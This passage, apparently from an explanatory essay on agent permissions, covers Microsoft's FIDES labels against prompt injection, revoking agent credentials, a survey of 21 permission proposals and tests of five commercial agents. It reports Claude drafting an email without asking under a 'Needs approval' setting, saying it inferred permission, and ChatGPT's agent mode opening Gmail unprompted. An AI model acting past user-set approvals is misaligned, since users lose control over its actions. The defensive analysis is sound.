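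Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, so developers can already try this approach. When a label blocks a call, the framework can request approval and name the tool and the label responsible. This is more useful than a generic prompt because the reviewer learns, for instance, that a stranger's text may have influenced a cancellation.

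By default, the release treats output from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, which is risky because a developer may forget to label one. For the support agent, an unlabelled email tool would let any customer's message influence `cancel_order` without a warning. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more work at first.

### Withdrawing a permission

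People change their minds, so they also need a way to reduce or withdraw an agent's permissions after approving them. If the order system looks up a credential in a central list on each use, deleting the entry stops the next request. If it only checks the signature and expiry, the credential keeps working until it expires. The ten-minute credential for order 123 would then work for up to ten minutes after the user withdrew approval. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but its core specification has no procedure for withdrawing a mandate early.

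Withdrawal can't reverse what has already happened. If the supervisor has second thoughts after the refund goes out, revoking the credential achieves nothing.

Researchers have largely neglected this problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

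### Why 21 proposals fall short

The survey divides each proposal into three stages. Users specify what they want, the system derives an internal policy from that, and a mechanism enforces the policy. A proposal can appear more than once in a row of the table.

| Stage | Approaches, with the number of proposals |
|---|---|
| Specifying | Ordinary language (6), a fixed list of options (5), labels (3), structured rules (2), program code (1), no input from the user (5) |
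| Deriving | Using the user's policy exactly (9), a model's prediction from the task or context (7), a model's translation (4), translation by ordinary software (2), no separate step (1) |
| Enforcing | Software without AI (12), code written by a model (4), a model's judgement (3), the user's decision (3), the tool's supplier (1), the agent's own compliance (1) |

Michael and Roesner look for three qualities in the proposals they survey: little effort for the user, a formal specification, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same answer every time. Twelve proposals aim for low effort, 11 for formal specification and 12 for deterministic enforcement, but Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieves all three. The qualities conflict. A user can write "Don't refund too much" with no effort, but a model has to interpret it. Changing the rule to "Refund ≤ $40" removes the need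 for interpretation, but then someone has to choose the number and remember to write the rule.

The survey's conclusion is slightly too strong. It lists FORGE under all three qualities and doesn't explain why FORGE falls short. Progent's current version may also qualify, since a model writes its formal rules and software enforces them. The survey used the August 2025 version and classed it among systems where users write the rules.

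In both systems, however, a model turns the user's words into rules, and no software can prove that the rules match what the user meant. Wang and colleagues cite a test of AgentSpec, another rule-based system, in which a model produced only 71% of the rules needed. The software would have enforced those rules perfectly, but the missing rules would have left gaps.

### Five commercial agents in May and June 2026

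Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial products in late May and early June 2026. They granted each one permissions where possible, gave it tasks under every setting, and then tried to revoke the access.

| Product | What they found |
|---|---|
| Claude | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Users couldn't revoke a session's access to a folder |
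| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked about every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users couldn't set permissions for its remote browser |
| Codex | Its automatic reviewer was off by default and, once on, applied to every tool in the session |

The Claude result is the most troubling because the tool was set to "Needs approval", so Claude should have asked first. The browser's log recorded that the draft needed no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weaker evidence than the log. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and told Anthropic on 2 July. Drafts are harmless enough that many companies would allow them without approval, but someone who chose "Needs approval" had decided otherwise, and the only stricter setting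 was to block the tool completely.

In Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but an earlier session kept them and could use them again if the user reopened it. The only remedies the researchers found were the operating system's own controls and uninstalling the app.

ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail without asking for approval, although chat mode required approval for the same action. Any approval request in agent mode would be generated by the model rather than triggered by a user-controlled setting.

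Most Claude apps now use auto mode by default, so automatic review there is an announced feature and no longer something users discover by accident. The survey reports no fix for the "Needs approval" behaviour or for Cowork's old sessions, so a company that relies on either should repeat the test on its current version.

### What fixed limits can't decide

Wang and colleagues make the best case for keeping a person involved. Users can't list every permission before a task begins, because new steps emerge along the way. Many decisions also depend on meaning. For example, whether an agent may delete all the `.tmp` files in a project depends on whether someone keeps anything important in them, which can't be determined by a rule about file names. The FIDES results show the effect of ignoring this, since nearly half of the banking tasks failed under rules that worked as intended.

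Michael and Roesner note that a customer-service agent serves many people with different goals, and that no single customer should determine its permissions. A customer can say whether she wants a product, but the company decides how much the agent may refund.

Those two decisions can be kept apart. Suppose the lamp arrives broken and the customer asks for her $40 back plus $15 for return postage. The restricted credential correctly blocks the payment because $55 is above its limit. The agent can then show a supervisor the request and a photo of the damage, and the supervisor can issue a new credential for $55 on order 123. If that approval is a mistake, the company loses $55, and the agent still can't act on any other order.
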